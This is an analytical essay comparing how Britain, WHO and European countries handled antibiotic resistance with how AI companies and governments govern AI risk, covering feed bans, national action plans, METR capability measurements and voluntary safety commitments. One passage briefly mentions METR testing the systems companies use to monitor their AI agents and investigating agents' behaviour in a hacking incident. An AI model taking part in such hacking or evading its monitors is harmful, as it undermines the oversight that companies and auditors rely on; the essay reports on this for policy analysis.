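British farmers bought about 69,000 tons of antibiotic feed in 1954 and 446,000 tons in 1959. The government had few laboratories that could check what was in feed or food, and it preferred informal agreements with industry to costly inspection. Most scientists also thought that a bacterium could pass resistance only to its own descendants. If so, resistance bred on a farm would stay there and fade once the farmer stopped using the drug.

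Herbert Williams Smith, a veterinary researcher, began to undermine that view in 1956 by showing that *E. coli* from pigs and chickens was more often resistant on farms that used antibiotics. He had trouble finding farms that used none for comparison. In 1960 he reported that animals and the people who looked after them carried largely identical resistant strains of *S. aureus*.

That year the government's research councils set up a committee under Lord Netherthorpe, who had just retired as president of the farmers' union. Braude, a member, asked Smith for conclusive evidence that resistant bacteria from farms had harmed anyone, and Smith had none. The members could not agree, so in 1962 they left the existing feeds alone and recommended extending them to calves. But they proposed that any new feed antibiotic be one that doctors and vets did not need.

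In 1965 the bacteriologists Naomi Datta and E. S. Anderson published evidence that *Salmonella* could pass resistance to other bacteria on plasmids, so resistance could spread beyond farms. Meanwhile a strain called Type 29 was spreading among calves. Anderson's laboratory identified 6 samples of it in the winter of 1962–63 and 800 two winters later, of which 784 were resistant. Investigators traced most of the resistant outbreaks to one calf dealer in Sussex, who sold young calves with six-week kits of antibiotic feed. Even with this source identified, officials had no legal power to stop the dealer.

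The committee's second report, finished in January 1967, called only for a review of antibiotics in farming and veterinary medicine. The Agricultural Research Council thought this unfair to vets and blocked publication. The health and agriculture ministries then argued over whether a new review should also cover human medicine. Late that year, fifteen babies died in Middlesbrough in an outbreak of resistant *E. coli*, and the publicity meant officials could not delay a decision much longer. Anderson said the strains might have come from people or from animals, so the outbreak did not provide the proof that Braude had asked for.

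Michael Swann's committee reported in November 1969, after about thirty more babies had died in Manchester. It accepted strong likelihood instead of proof and recommended that farmers should need a prescription to buy feed containing penicillin or tetracyclines. The rule took effect on 1 March 1971 (Hansard, 1971). Vets could still prescribe the same drugs at higher doses, and farm use kept growing. The European Union did not end all growth promotion with antibiotics until 2006.

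Parliament had taken six years to loosen the 1947 rule, and Britain took another eighteen to partly tighten it again. In 1947 the government only had to continue an existing control, before much business had grown up around the drug, but by 1969 it had to take something away from an industry. If the permission for feed had carried a five-year limit like the one Mellor had wanted, it would have forced a review in 1958, after Smith's first warning.

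### From national rules to a global plan

The European Economic Community passed rules close to Swann's in 1970, while similar efforts in the United States failed. Little happened internationally for decades. Kirchhelle and Podolsky attribute this partly to international health law, which had developed around single diseases, such as cholera, that governments could report and stop at borders. But resistance occurs in many species, including harmless ones, and comes from using drugs that people need.

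No one knew how far antibiotic use would have to fall, or which countries and industries should make the cuts. Rich countries had used antibiotics heavily for longer, and many poor countries still lacked them. Drug companies and agribusiness had an interest in leaving things as they were.

The first sustained calls for global action came from scientists. In 1981 Stuart Levy, a doctor and researcher at Tufts University, collected the signatures of 147 scientists from 27 countries for a statement on the worldwide misuse of antibiotics. WHO did not publish a global strategy until 2001, and launched it on 11 September, the day of the terrorist attacks in the United States. The Global Action Plan followed in 2015, seventy years after Fleming's lecture, and did not bind the countries that adopted it. Kirchhelle and Podolsky note that at least 248 international reports had dealt with resistance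 since 1945, so a lack of warnings does not explain the delay.

### The 1940s and AI, compared in 2023 and again in 2026

In April 2023, Stewart directly compared this history with AI on five features: how far ahead the warning came, how novel the threat was, how much scientists agreed, how complex the prediction was and how quickly people could learn from mistakes. He concluded that both problems required complex predictions about novel risks years ahead, but that scientists agreed far more about resistance and people could learn from mistakes more quickly. The study covers advanced AI in general, particularly superhuman systems, so its results apply only partly to diffuse harms, and several are now dated.

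Stewart dated the urgency of resistance to the late 1960s, at least twenty years after Fleming's warning, and compared this delay with the sixteen years that had passed since the first Singularity Summit, a 2006 conference on advanced AI. Stewart admitted that the choice of date was a judgement. Resistant infections had appeared three years before Fleming's warning, and most hospital *S. aureus* infections were resistant within a few years of it. AI now shows a similar overlap, as some diffuse harms, such as the large number of unreliable answers on Stack Overflow, are already here while the larger ones remain forecasts.

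In 2023, AI seemed a more novel threat than antimicrobial resistance because bacteriologists could grow resistant bacteria in a dish, while AI researchers had no superhuman intelligence to study. That contrast is weaker now because researchers can study dangerous conduct in real AI systems. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents and has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Researchers still cannot test how a whole society will respond to these systems.

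To gauge scientific concern, Stewart used a 2022 survey in which 18% of machine-learning experts called the problem of aligning AI with human aims unreal or unimportant, so most of them did not dismiss it. The contrast with the 1940s also rests on uneven evidence, because the "unanimous" view of 1947 came from four advisers the government had chosen. Some scientists were less worried, including the bacteriologist Amalia Voureka, who found in 1948 that resistant bacteria could become sensitive again.

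Concern about AI has since grown, at least inside the companies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported a September call for a slowdown by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. The letter doesn't show how common this concern is among employees, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's later plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they bind. The letter was also about the speed of AI development, which is a different worry from loneliness or the slow loss of political influence. Still, Stewart's verdict on concern would need qualifying today.

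Agreement about the danger may matter less than it seems. British health officials understood the danger as well in 1953 as in 1947, but they lost to people who wanted cheaper meat.

Stewart argued that Fleming's prediction was a chain of fairly easy steps: penicillin would become plentiful, somebody would make it into a pill, and patients would misuse it. A doctor writing in 1944 did not foresee the pill and thought self-treatment unlikely because penicillin was awkward to administer. But Fleming's prediction left out animals, which by 1963 were taking about 44% of Britain's antibiotics. Some of that treated or prevented disease, but some was used to make animals grow faster, a use nobody had discovered when Fleming spoke. Forecasts of diffuse AI harms probably have similar gaps, which is a reason to prefer rules that cover new uses by default.

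Feedback on antibiotic resistance was fast in the laboratory in the 1940s but slow everywhere else. Stewart found no study from before 1957 of how common resistant strains were outside hospitals. Stewart still judged the feedback good enough to have prevented a worst case for several decades, which is generous given how many people resistance now kills. The gap between laboratory and real-world feedback is wider in AI. Developers can test a new model in days, but measuring its effects on friendships or voters' influence could take years.

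### How fast AI moves

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time skilled people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

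| Step in the response to AMR | Time taken | Doublings of AI time horizons in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the Swann committee | 9 months | 2.5 |
| From the Swann report to the feed rule | 16 months | 4.4 |
| From a national plan to a measurable effect | About 5 years | 17 |
| From WHO's first strategy to the Global Action Plan | 14 years | 47 |
| From permission for antibiotic feed to its partial withdrawal | 18 years | 60 |

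Seventeen doublings would multiply the horizon by about 100,000, and nobody can sensibly extend the trend that far. The first two rows are more useful. The length of the longest task a model could handle would have grown almost sixfold while British ministries argued over who should sit on a committee, and more than twentyfold between that committee's report and the rule it led to.

Resistance can spread quickly, however. Type 29 went from 6 samples to 800 in two years, doubling about every three and a half months. Even after adjusting for the growing number of *Salmonella* samples sent to the laboratory, its share doubled about every four months, close to METR's figure for AI. But an outbreak runs out of new calves to infect, and the share of resistant bacteria cannot pass 100%. Penicillin-resistant *S. aureus* spread more slowly, taking about twenty years to go from rare to dominant outside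 hospitals.

A time horizon also measures a model's ability rather than the harm it causes. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can do a week's programming changes an office only after people buy it, trust it and reorganise their work. Diffuse harms depend on this slower process of adoption as well as on the model.

### Which harms leave enough time

The AMR measures that would be too slow for AI are mostly those that wait for proof of harm, as Braude demanded, for agreement among every interested party, or for governments to act voluntarily, one by one. They would fail against any harm that grows with the models' abilities. A group of AI agents that share a flaw could do its damage before a committee could be set up, so someone would already need to have the power to shut the agents down.

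With open-weight models, even a quick response comes too late, because nobody can recall the copies. The decision before release is therefore the one that counts, and the 1947 Act, which kept a control in place before the market had formed, is a better model for it than the Swann report. But early control can keep a useful product from people because of a theory that proves partly wrong, as Fleming's did. Mellor's expiry date was a fair answer to that problem, and it would work as well for permissions as for restrictions.

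Some diffuse AI harms develop about as slowly as institutions act. Relying on chatbots for company changes how people live over years, and the loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes would happen through hiring, taxation and law, which change slowly. National plans, repeated surveys and gradual changes to the law could arrive in time to address these harms.

Dependence can form before the harm becomes visible. British sales of antibiotic feed grew more than sixfold in the five years before the first committee met, and by then withdrawing it meant changing how farmers raised animals. A company that has replaced its staff with AI, or a teenager who has grown up with a chatbot for a friend, would have similar trouble giving it up. The deadline for acting on slow harms is therefore the point at which people can no longer easily go back, which may come years before anyone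 can prove the damage.

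## Global targets and national action plans

Since 2015, governments have dealt with AMR mainly by writing plans, and nearly every country now has one. These national plans are part of a system that starts with a global plan and also includes a yearly survey and United Nations declarations. No part of this system is legally binding.

### From a global plan to a global target

The World Health Assembly endorsed the first Global Action Plan in May 2015 and urged WHO's 194 member states to have national plans by 2017. The global plan had five objectives: public awareness, surveillance and research, infection prevention, better use of antimicrobials, and investment in new drugs, vaccines and tests. Governments could endorse the global plan without changing their laws or budgets.

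Each government was then supposed to write its own plan, using a manual from WHO and its partners, and to fill in the TrACSS survey every year. Outsiders have little chance to check the survey answers. Many of the questions ask an official to pick which of five statements, from A to E, fits best. On resistance in people, for instance, A describes a country that cannot produce any data, and E describes a country whose national system links resistance to drug use.

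The UN General Assembly's 2016 political declaration gave this arrangement the backing of heads of state but set no numerical targets. The 2024 declaration set several, including a 10% reduction in annual deaths associated with bacterial AMR by 2030, from a baseline of 4.95 million in 2019 to about 4.46 million. Governments also agreed that at least 60% of countries should have funded plans by 2030.

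No country is assigned a share of the 10% reduction in deaths, so if deaths fall by only 3%, no particular government has broken a commitment. The death total is also a modelled estimate. Naghavi and colleagues put it at 4.71 million for 2021, 5% below the baseline and so apparently halfway to the target. But that figure and the baseline come from separate rounds of modelling, and some infections other than COVID-19 became rarer during the pandemic, so the drop may have nothing to do with AMR policy.

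The Global Action Plan for 2026 to 2036 repeats the 10% target and adds a sixth objective, on governance, financing and accountability. Under the draft that WHO put before the Assembly in May 2026, countries should place their coordinating body under the head of state or a senior minister, cost their plans, and supplement TrACSS with "independent monitoring and joint external evaluation". Outside evaluation would correct the survey's main weakness, but the draft does not specify who would do it or what would follow from a bad result, and measurable national indicators remain optional. The targets for farming and the environment have no numbers. The draft includes an estimate that cutting livestock use by 30% within five years could add US$120 billion to world output, yet its target is only to "reduce" that use. A separate monitoring framework may fill some of these gaps.

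### What happens when a country does not deliver

WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 of the 183 countries that replied to the 2026 survey had a national action plan, up from 79 in 2017. Only 22% reported both the necessary funding and full implementation.

Results from earlier rounds allow a rough comparison. *The global governance of antimicrobial resistance* (Munkholm and Rubin, 2020) reports those for 2018–19, and *Antimicrobial resistance in food-producing animals*, an article on Israeli policy, reports those for 2021.

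| Survey | Countries that replied | Had a plan | Had funding and were carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 162 | 117 (72%) | 26 (16%) |
| 2021 | 136 | about 120 (88%) | 20% (funding only) |
| 2026 | 183 | 173 (95%) | 22% |

The survey questions changed between rounds, so small differences mean little. Still, plans spread quickly, while the share of countries that fund and carry them out rose by about six percentage points in seven years. At that pace, the goal of 60% by 2030 looks out of reach. The 2026 survey also found other gaps. Only 36% of countries had a national reference laboratory equipped to test the selected bacteria and fungi, against a target of 80% by 2030, and 63% had guidelines on appropriate use.

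Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate* reported that 10% of countries had dedicated domestic funding in 2024 and 29% had costed and budgeted plans. Foreign aid and the reliance on governments' assessments of their own progress may partly explain why the 10% figure is lower than the 22% in the 2026 survey.

WHO cannot penalise a country that ignores its national action plan, and the plan gives other governments no rights against that country. Publicity is the only pressure, and each government scores its own progress. Munkholm and Rubin found signs that officials fill in the self-assessment form loosely. Latvia reported in 2018 that its parliament had approved a plan, and in 2019 that the plan was still being developed. In the database, Cambodia had the top mark for implementation in 2018, although it had made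 no data available that year.

When governments fall short of their commitments, the usual response is to ask them to recommit. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) reported in October 2026 that action lagged far behind the commitments made two years earlier. Some governments could do more but choose not to, while others lack laboratories, vets and money, which a request to recommit does not provide. These shortages are the weakest-link problems that Weldon and colleagues described, and aid for them comes through separate channels.

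### What governments wrote

Munkholm and Rubin used plagiarism software to compare 59 national plans in English with the global plan. On average, 8.4% of a national plan repeated the global text word for word. The share was 16.1% in Kenya and 2.4% in Denmark, and it tended to be higher in poorer countries (r = −0.36 between income and overlap). Some national plans had far more in common with each other than with the global plan. About two-thirds of India's plan matched Afghanistan's, and both came out in spring 2017.

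An 8% overlap is small, and some of it must be names and stock phrases. Munkholm and Rubin's comparison of content is more revealing. They searched each plan for key terms from the global objectives and from the specific actions under them. On awareness, the average plan contained 97% of the terms for the objective but only 31% of those for the actions. On better use of antimicrobials, the figures were 100% and 35%. Infection prevention was the exception, with 76% of the action terms.

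They described this as "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation adopts the form of good practice without its function. The survey results partly support this, since 117 countries had plans but only 26 were carrying them out with funding and monitoring in place. However, plans closer to the global text were implemented neither better nor worse than others, and implementation did not differ clearly by country income. The study therefore shows a gap between writing plans and carrying them out, but does not show that copying caused it.

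Ranking countries by their written plans can give odd results. *A review of national action plans on antimicrobial resistance* (Willemsen, Reid and Assefa, 2022) scored 70 WHO-approved plans on how well they matched the global objectives, whether they named contributors from several sectors, and whether they analysed the country's strengths and weaknesses. Nine plans received full marks, including those of Liberia and Laos, and none of the nine came from Europe or the Americas. The Netherlands, whose plan was brief, scored zero for collaboration and analysis. Liberia's plan described poor infrastructure and inadequate supply management, which had kept the country from acting on AMR. A plan can earn marks in this kind of review for describing such problems frankly, even if the country has not solved them.

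### Effects on antibiotic sales

*An assessment of antimicrobial resistance national action plans* (O'Neill, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tracked retail sales of 41 essential antibiotics in 68 high- and middle-income countries from 2014 to 2023 to find out whether plans change what people do. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries that adopt a plan with the change over the same period in countries that have not. If sales fall by ten doses per person in countries with a plan and by seven in countries without one, the estimated effect of the plan is a reduction of three doses per person. This method assumes that, without the plan, sales would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

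Adoption did not reduce total sales. The estimated effect was a rise of 408 doses per 1,000 people per quarter, with a plausible range from a fall of 69 to a rise of 885.

O'Neill and colleagues then separated the 37 countries with high-scoring plans from the 31 with weaker plans or none. WHO sorts antibiotics into Access drugs, which carry the least risk of resistance, Watch drugs, which call for more caution, and Reserve drugs, which doctors should keep as a last resort. In countries with high-scoring plans, the Access share of sales rose by 3.1 percentage points relative to the other group, and the Watch share fell by 3.0 points. These countries also sold less azithromycin, an antibiotic that many doctors tried against COVID-19, in the first year of the pandemic.

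The shift towards Access drugs came from Germany and Switzerland, the first countries to adopt a high-scoring plan, and appeared about seven years after adoption. Two rich countries with strong health systems are weak evidence for O'Neill and colleagues' conclusion that a high-quality plan is an effective policy tool. The study's figures also leave out hospitals.

*Global policy responses to antimicrobial resistance, 2021–22* (Patel, Moghaddam, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier work by Patel and colleagues that produced the plan scores. It rates 161 countries and territories on 54 indicators and converts the ratings into a score from 0 (Djibouti) to 100 (Norway). Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths associated with resistance (r = −0.48), so the score accounts for about 23% of the variation in these deaths between countries. Infection prevention had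 the strongest link with a lower burden, followed by surveillance and stewardship.

Income may confound this result. Rich countries generally scored higher, and they also tend to have the infrastructure and effective government that Collignon and colleagues linked to lower resistance. Income may also confound a study of 73 countries described by One Health Trust (2025), in which stronger and more sustained national action was associated with slower growth in resistance and lower antibiotic use.

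### The five-year effect

In *Evaluation of antimicrobial resistance governance across 193 countries*, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to measure both governance and its effect. To build a governance index, they asked experts to rate possible indicators in two rounds, and 38 completed both. Of these, 23 worked in mainland China, though their ratings did not differ reliably from the others'. The index has 46 indicators: 12 on policy design, 22 on implementation and 12 on monitoring. The weights combine the experts' judgement with a statistical measure that gives more weight to indicators on which countries differ most.

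AMR governance scores rose from 30.7 out of 100 in 2017 to 44.5 in 2022, and policy design advanced faster than implementation, according to EMJ's *AMR Governance Improving, But Resistance Still Rising*. But 35 of the 46 indicators used by Chen and colleagues come from TrACSS, a survey in which governments assess themselves. Seven others come from the national action plans and four from other sources, such as vaccination records. Much of the rise therefore consists of governments rating themselves higher. Some of that must reflect real work, and some may reflect practice in filling in the form.

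To test whether plans work, Chen and colleagues used the year each country adopted its plan, rather than the index, and compared later changes with those in countries that had no plan at the time. They measured resistance with a score covering 18 combinations of bacterium and drug. After adjustment for income, health spending and other differences, the score improved in the fifth year after adoption, stayed better in the sixth, and then showed no clear effect. When they left out the pandemic years, the improvement began in the third year, faded after the fifth and returned in the eighth. Across all versions of the analysis, they found no effect on antimicrobial use, on deaths caused by resistance or on deaths associated with it.

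Chen and colleagues conclude that their results support a causal interpretation. The best argument for this is that three statistical models, including two designed for policies that countries adopt at different times, agree on the delayed improvement. The effect is small, though. In their simplest model, which averages over all the years after adoption, adopters did no better than countries that never adopted a plan (a difference of −0.05 points). Early adopters gained 1.14 points on later ones, and later adopters lost 1.10 points against early ones, probably because the early group was still improving. The weighted average of these three comparisons is about 0.13 points. By contrast, the 29 countries where resistance scores improved most had moved 5 to 26 points beyond their own earlier trend by 2021.

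Something other than national action plans must have driven much of the improvement in those 29 countries. In 2015, the year of the first Global Action Plan, 27 of them were already ahead of their earlier trend, but only five had adopted a plan before then. Belarus made the third-largest gain, although O'Neill and colleagues list it as having no plan. Israel is also among the 29, and its government reported in the 2021 survey that it had not yet developed a plan.

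The data are also weaker than their coverage of 193 countries suggests. The resistance scores are complete only because modellers estimated the missing values. A third of the score comes from the resistance of one hospital bacterium, *Acinetobacter baumannii*, to last-line drugs. Figures on antimicrobial use in animals existed only for 2020, and those for humans stopped in 2018, so the study had little chance of detecting any effect on use. Adopting a plan could also change which patients a country tests, which would change the resistant share of its samples even if resistance stayed the same.

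National action plans may have helped a little after about five years, but the evidence does not show how they helped or whether they saved lives.

### Which parts of a plan went with better results

Chen and colleagues also tested 14 aspects of governance within the group of 29. The two that stood out were involving several sectors, such as health, farming and the environment, and monitoring antimicrobial use. Both were also associated with better resistance scores in 17 countries that had adopted plans before 2015.

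These results are tentative. With 14 tests, one or two will often look significant by chance, and after correction for this, neither aspect met the usual 5% standard in the group of 29 (the adjusted values were 6.5% and 8.2%). Neither mattered in countries with moderate improvement. When Chen and colleagues dropped the pandemic years, most of the associations in the group of 29 disappeared. Still, Patel and colleagues also found a link between surveillance and a lower burden.

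The scores for accountability and for sustainability, which includes budgets, predicted nothing. This does not show that money and oversight do not matter, because the sustainability score mostly reflects officials' survey answers and the accountability score reflects what the plan contained on paper.

### Paper compliance and groundwork

Critics can point out that plans let governments look active. A minister can publish a plan, report it to WHO and count it as progress, but 173 plans have not produced a detectable fall in deaths. Drafting them also takes up time that officials could spend on infection control.

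*Reassessing antimicrobial resistance governance in Latin America* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Diaz-Madriz and colleagues, 2026) proposes antimicrobial consumption as the main measure of whether countries are carrying out their plans. This would be an improvement, because consumption is harder to inflate than governments' ratings of themselves. But Collignon and colleagues found that consumption explains only part of resistance, and a rise in consumption can be good in countries where patients go without antibiotics. Munkholm and Rubin propose making each country's commitments legally binding and having an outside body review them every five years.

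Defenders of plans see them as groundwork because a plan gives an office responsibility for the problem, brings ministries together and gives officials a document to cite when they ask for money. Before the Type 29 outbreak of the 1960s, a plan might have shown British officials that they had no legal power over a dealer like the one behind the outbreak.

Countries also deserve some credit for how quickly they joined in. In 2014 the UN called on states to write plans on business and human rights, and four years later only 21 had done so, as Munkholm and Rubin noted. In about the same time, 117 countries wrote AMR plans. Reporting has grown too. In 2020, 87 countries took part in GLASS, and in 2025, 104 countries sent it data, while 157 contributed to the database on drug use in animals.

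It is plausible that national plans lay the groundwork for later action. If so, countries with plans should later do things that countries without them do not. The clearest example so far is the change in the mix of drugs sold in Germany and Switzerland, but both countries had the laboratories, insurers and regulators to act without a global plan. For most other countries, the test is whether money and rules follow in the next decade.

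### National AI strategies and company frameworks

No global AI plan has a numerical target like the one for AMR deaths. The nearest equivalent to the first Global Action Plan is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 states adopted in 2021 and which is not binding either. Many governments also have national AI strategies, beginning with Canada's in 2017. Like AMR plans, these have objectives, committees and sometimes budgets, but their main purpose is usually to build up research, skills and industry, whereas AMR plans are meant to reduce a harm. Achieving everything in a typical AI strategy would lead more people and companies to use AI, and could increase diffuse harm.

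Promises about the dangers of AI come mainly from companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model too risky and what the company will do if a model approaches them. By 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with such frameworks.

As with an AMR plan, the organisation that makes the promise usually also judges whether it has kept it, and it can change the promise. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is like the supplier in the 100-user example who turns the harmful setting off only while its competitors do the same.

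Company frameworks have two advantages over national plans. A developer controls its own model, whereas a health ministry that adopts a plan still has to change the behaviour of doctors, farmers and patients. Outsiders also sometimes check a developer's account. In November 2026, METR concluded from internal data that an August risk report by Anthropic had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. TrACSS has no reviewer of this kind. But METR depended on access that Anthropic granted, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

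The larger limitation for diffuse risks is that company frameworks mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. A company could follow its framework fully without addressing loneliness, large numbers of unreliable answers or the replacement of its customers' staff.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January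 2027.

These commitments are easier to check than the UN's targets for 2030. Journalists and officials can check whether each company has an auditor by the new year, and they have only six companies to watch. The use of outside auditors is also a real difference from TrACSS, if the auditors can see what they need and publish what they find.

But hiring an auditor, like adopting a plan, is the easy first step. The companies are due to appoint auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have no common standard to apply. Missing a deadline would embarrass a company and perhaps displease the administration, but the accord itself carries no legal penalty.

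State law is starting to add that force. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Voluntary frameworks probably made these laws easier to write, because legislators could require what leading companies already did. If so, the frameworks laid the groundwork for binding law in about two years, whereas AMR plans took five or more to show any effect.

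### What AI commitments lack

Monitoring use is one of the promising features of AMR plans, and AI developers could do it more easily than any health ministry. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can estimate how many people use it for companionship, how often, and whether that use is growing. But the accord's deadlines concern teams, auditors and controls, and the frameworks concern what models can do. Neither gives the public regular figures on use, and nobody has complete figures for open-weight models.

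Involvement across sectors is also missing. The accord sets deadlines for six companies, but not for the employers who replace staff, the schools that adopt chatbots or the many small firms that sell AI companions. Governments could include these groups through national AI strategies, which often already involve several ministries, but they would have to add reducing particular harms to the strategies' aims.

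Infection prevention, which had the strongest link with a lower burden in Patel and colleagues' data, protects people regardless of how prescribers behave. The AI counterpart would be measures that reduce people's exposure regardless of what developers do, such as other sources of company for isolated people or human checks on automated decisions. Developers cannot put most of these measures in place, so commitments by developers are the wrong way to secure them.

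A national plan suits this last group of measures best, because they involve slow work spread across ministries. A government that wrote one could avoid two of the AMR chain's faults with little effort by giving each ministry its own share of a measurable target and having someone outside those ministries score the results.

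## Rules on use and how they were enforced

A national plan commits a ministry, but doctors, vets and farmers decide how many antimicrobials people and animals receive. Some governments influenced those decisions by controlling a point in the drugs' supply. Denmark had 12.7 million pigs on 3,226 farms in 2017, too many to watch. But a drug passes through a factory, a feed mill or pharmacy, and the hands of a vet and a farmer before it reaches a pig, and a government can regulate any of these stages.

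### Feed bans in Denmark and the European Union

In 1994, growth promoters made up more than half of the antimicrobials that Danish animals consumed. One of them, avoparcin, is closely related to vancomycin, then one of the few drugs available against some multidrug-resistant hospital infections. Researchers in Britain, Germany and Denmark found vancomycin-resistant enterococci, a type of gut bacteria, outside hospitals. Vets had not treated food animals with vancomycin, so the researchers suspected the avoparcin in their feed. Denmark banned avoparcin in May 1995 (Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues, 2007, *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program*).

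Farmers still had other growth promoters, and total use kept rising until 1998. The government banned a second drug, virginiamycin, in January of that year. A month later the cattle, chicken and pig industries voluntarily stopped using growth promoters, except in young pigs, where they stopped at the end of 1999. The EU banned avoparcin in 1997, six other growth promoters in 1999 and the rest from January 2006.

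An international expert panel reviewed the Danish results in WHO's *Impacts of antimicrobial growth promoter termination in Denmark* (2003). Antimicrobial use in livestock fell by 54%, from 206 tonnes in 1994 to 94 tonnes in 2001. Most pigs went from receiving antimicrobials for most of their lives to receiving them for about 8 days out of 170.

Resistance fell too, though at different speeds. In chickens, fewer than 3% of the enterococci of the main species tested were resistant to vancomycin by 2005. In pigs, the avoparcin ban made no difference at first. Hammerum and colleagues explain that the gene for vancomycin resistance sat on the same mobile piece of DNA as a gene for resistance to macrolides, a different group of antibiotics. Farmers were still giving pigs the macrolide tylosin, which favoured bacteria carrying both genes. Vancomycin resistance in pigs fell only after farmers cut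 their use of tylosin in 1998. Even in chickens, a more sensitive test still detected vancomycin-resistant enterococci in 47% of droppings fifteen years after the EU ban, according to *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals*.

Nobody has shown that the bans saved patients. The WHO panel had few data from healthy people, and infections resistant to these drugs were rare in Denmark both before and after the bans. The bans were meant to shrink a reservoir of resistance before it caused problems in hospitals.

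The bans led to more diarrhoea and deaths among young pigs, and to slower growth. The WHO panel put the net cost at €1.04 per pig, just over 1% of production costs, but left out what some farmers spent on changing how they kept their animals. It also noted that the loss of two growth promoters probably explained most of the diarrhoea, and that these would soon have been withdrawn anyway because the EU considered them toxic to farm workers. eFeedLink's *EU Ban on Antibiotic May Be Bad for Animal Health* (2003) reported that critics, after a meeting sponsored by the animal-drug company Elanco, argued that a full EU ban would harm animals and do little for people. Pew, which campaigned for limits in the United States, countered in its *Comprehensive Fact Sheet* (2010) that Danish livestock production had grown since the ban.

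The more serious objection is that farmers replaced growth promoters with therapeutic antimicrobials, which are used to treat disease. *Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production* reports that total use in Danish animals fell by 35% between 1996 and 2003 while therapeutic use roughly doubled. The WHO panel found therapeutic use in 2000 and 2001 to be about the same as in 1994. The two accounts start from different years, and 1996 was probably a low starting point, because therapeutic use peaked in 1994 and in 1995 the government capped vets' profits from selling drugs. Either way, some farmers did make the switch, and use in pigs grew by another 27% between 2002 and 2004. Dutch veterinary sales also rose strongly in the 2000s, which *Consumption of Antimicrobials in Pigs, Veal Calves, and Broilers in The Netherlands* partly attributes to the EU ban.

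### Denmark's yellow card

A ban on growth promoters restricts drugs by purpose, and a vet can often prescribe them for another purpose. Denmark's next rule was based on the amount used. It relied on VetStat, a database where pharmacies, feed mills and vets report the drugs supplied to each farm, the age group of the animals and the prescribing vet.

In 2010 the government set limits for each age group of pigs at twice the average use, measured in daily doses per 100 animals per day. The first limit for newly weaned pigs was 28, so about 28 in every 100 could be on treatment on an average day. By January 2018 the government had lowered it to 20.2. *Close to a Decade of Decrease in Antimicrobial Usage* (Lopes Antunes and Jensen, 2020) describes the penalties. A farmer above the limit got a "yellow card" and nine months to get below it. A farmer who failed had to bring in a second vet, follow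 a plan, accept quarterly inspections and pay for all of it. EMA and EFSA, the EU's medicines and food-safety agencies, note that the authorities could also stop a farm from keeping antimicrobials for use in feed and water. The authorities could withdraw the card if a major disease outbreak justified the high use.

Officials sent warning letters to the heaviest users in the summer of 2010 and issued the first cards in August 2011. Between those dates, antimicrobial use fell by about half in the herds of weaned and fattening pigs with the highest use. Farmers were responding to a credible threat, since nobody had yet received a card. Across the sector, use per pig fell by 25% between 2009 and 2011.

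Lopes Antunes and Jensen had no comparison group. They sorted herds by their antimicrobial use in 2008 and 2009, so some of the heaviest users would have moved closer to the average even without a rule. This does not easily explain why the sharp fall began in the quarter when the letters went out.

Vets and farmers also found ways round the limit. Until 2014 the official size of a "daily dose" differed between brands of the same drug, so a vet could lower a farm's recorded use by prescribing another brand. Use rose slowly between 2012 and 2014, until the government standardised the doses and lowered the limits. Some farms probably escaped a card because the register overstated how many pigs they had.

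### Dutch targets and benchmarks

The Netherlands added national targets after outbreaks of multidrug-resistant bacteria. The government demanded that antimicrobial use in farm animals fall 50% below its 2009 level by 2013 and 70% by 2015. An independent authority set benchmarks for individual farms in 2011. Since 2012 only vets have been allowed to dispense the drugs, and each farmer must have a contract with one vet, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. The industry ran much of the system, backed by public inspectors.

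*A summary index for antimicrobial resistance in food animals in the Netherlands* records a 56% fall in veterinary antibiotics, from 495 tonnes in 2009 to 217 tonnes in 2013, which met the first target. Progress then slowed, and the reduction was only 58% in 2014. *The Next Step to Further Decrease Veterinary Antibiotic Applications* puts it at almost 70% after about ten years, with most sectors no longer making progress. The reduction had reached 77.4% by 2022, according to *The development and application of performance indicators to assess veterinarians' adherence*, which also reports that resistance in farm animals fell afterwards.

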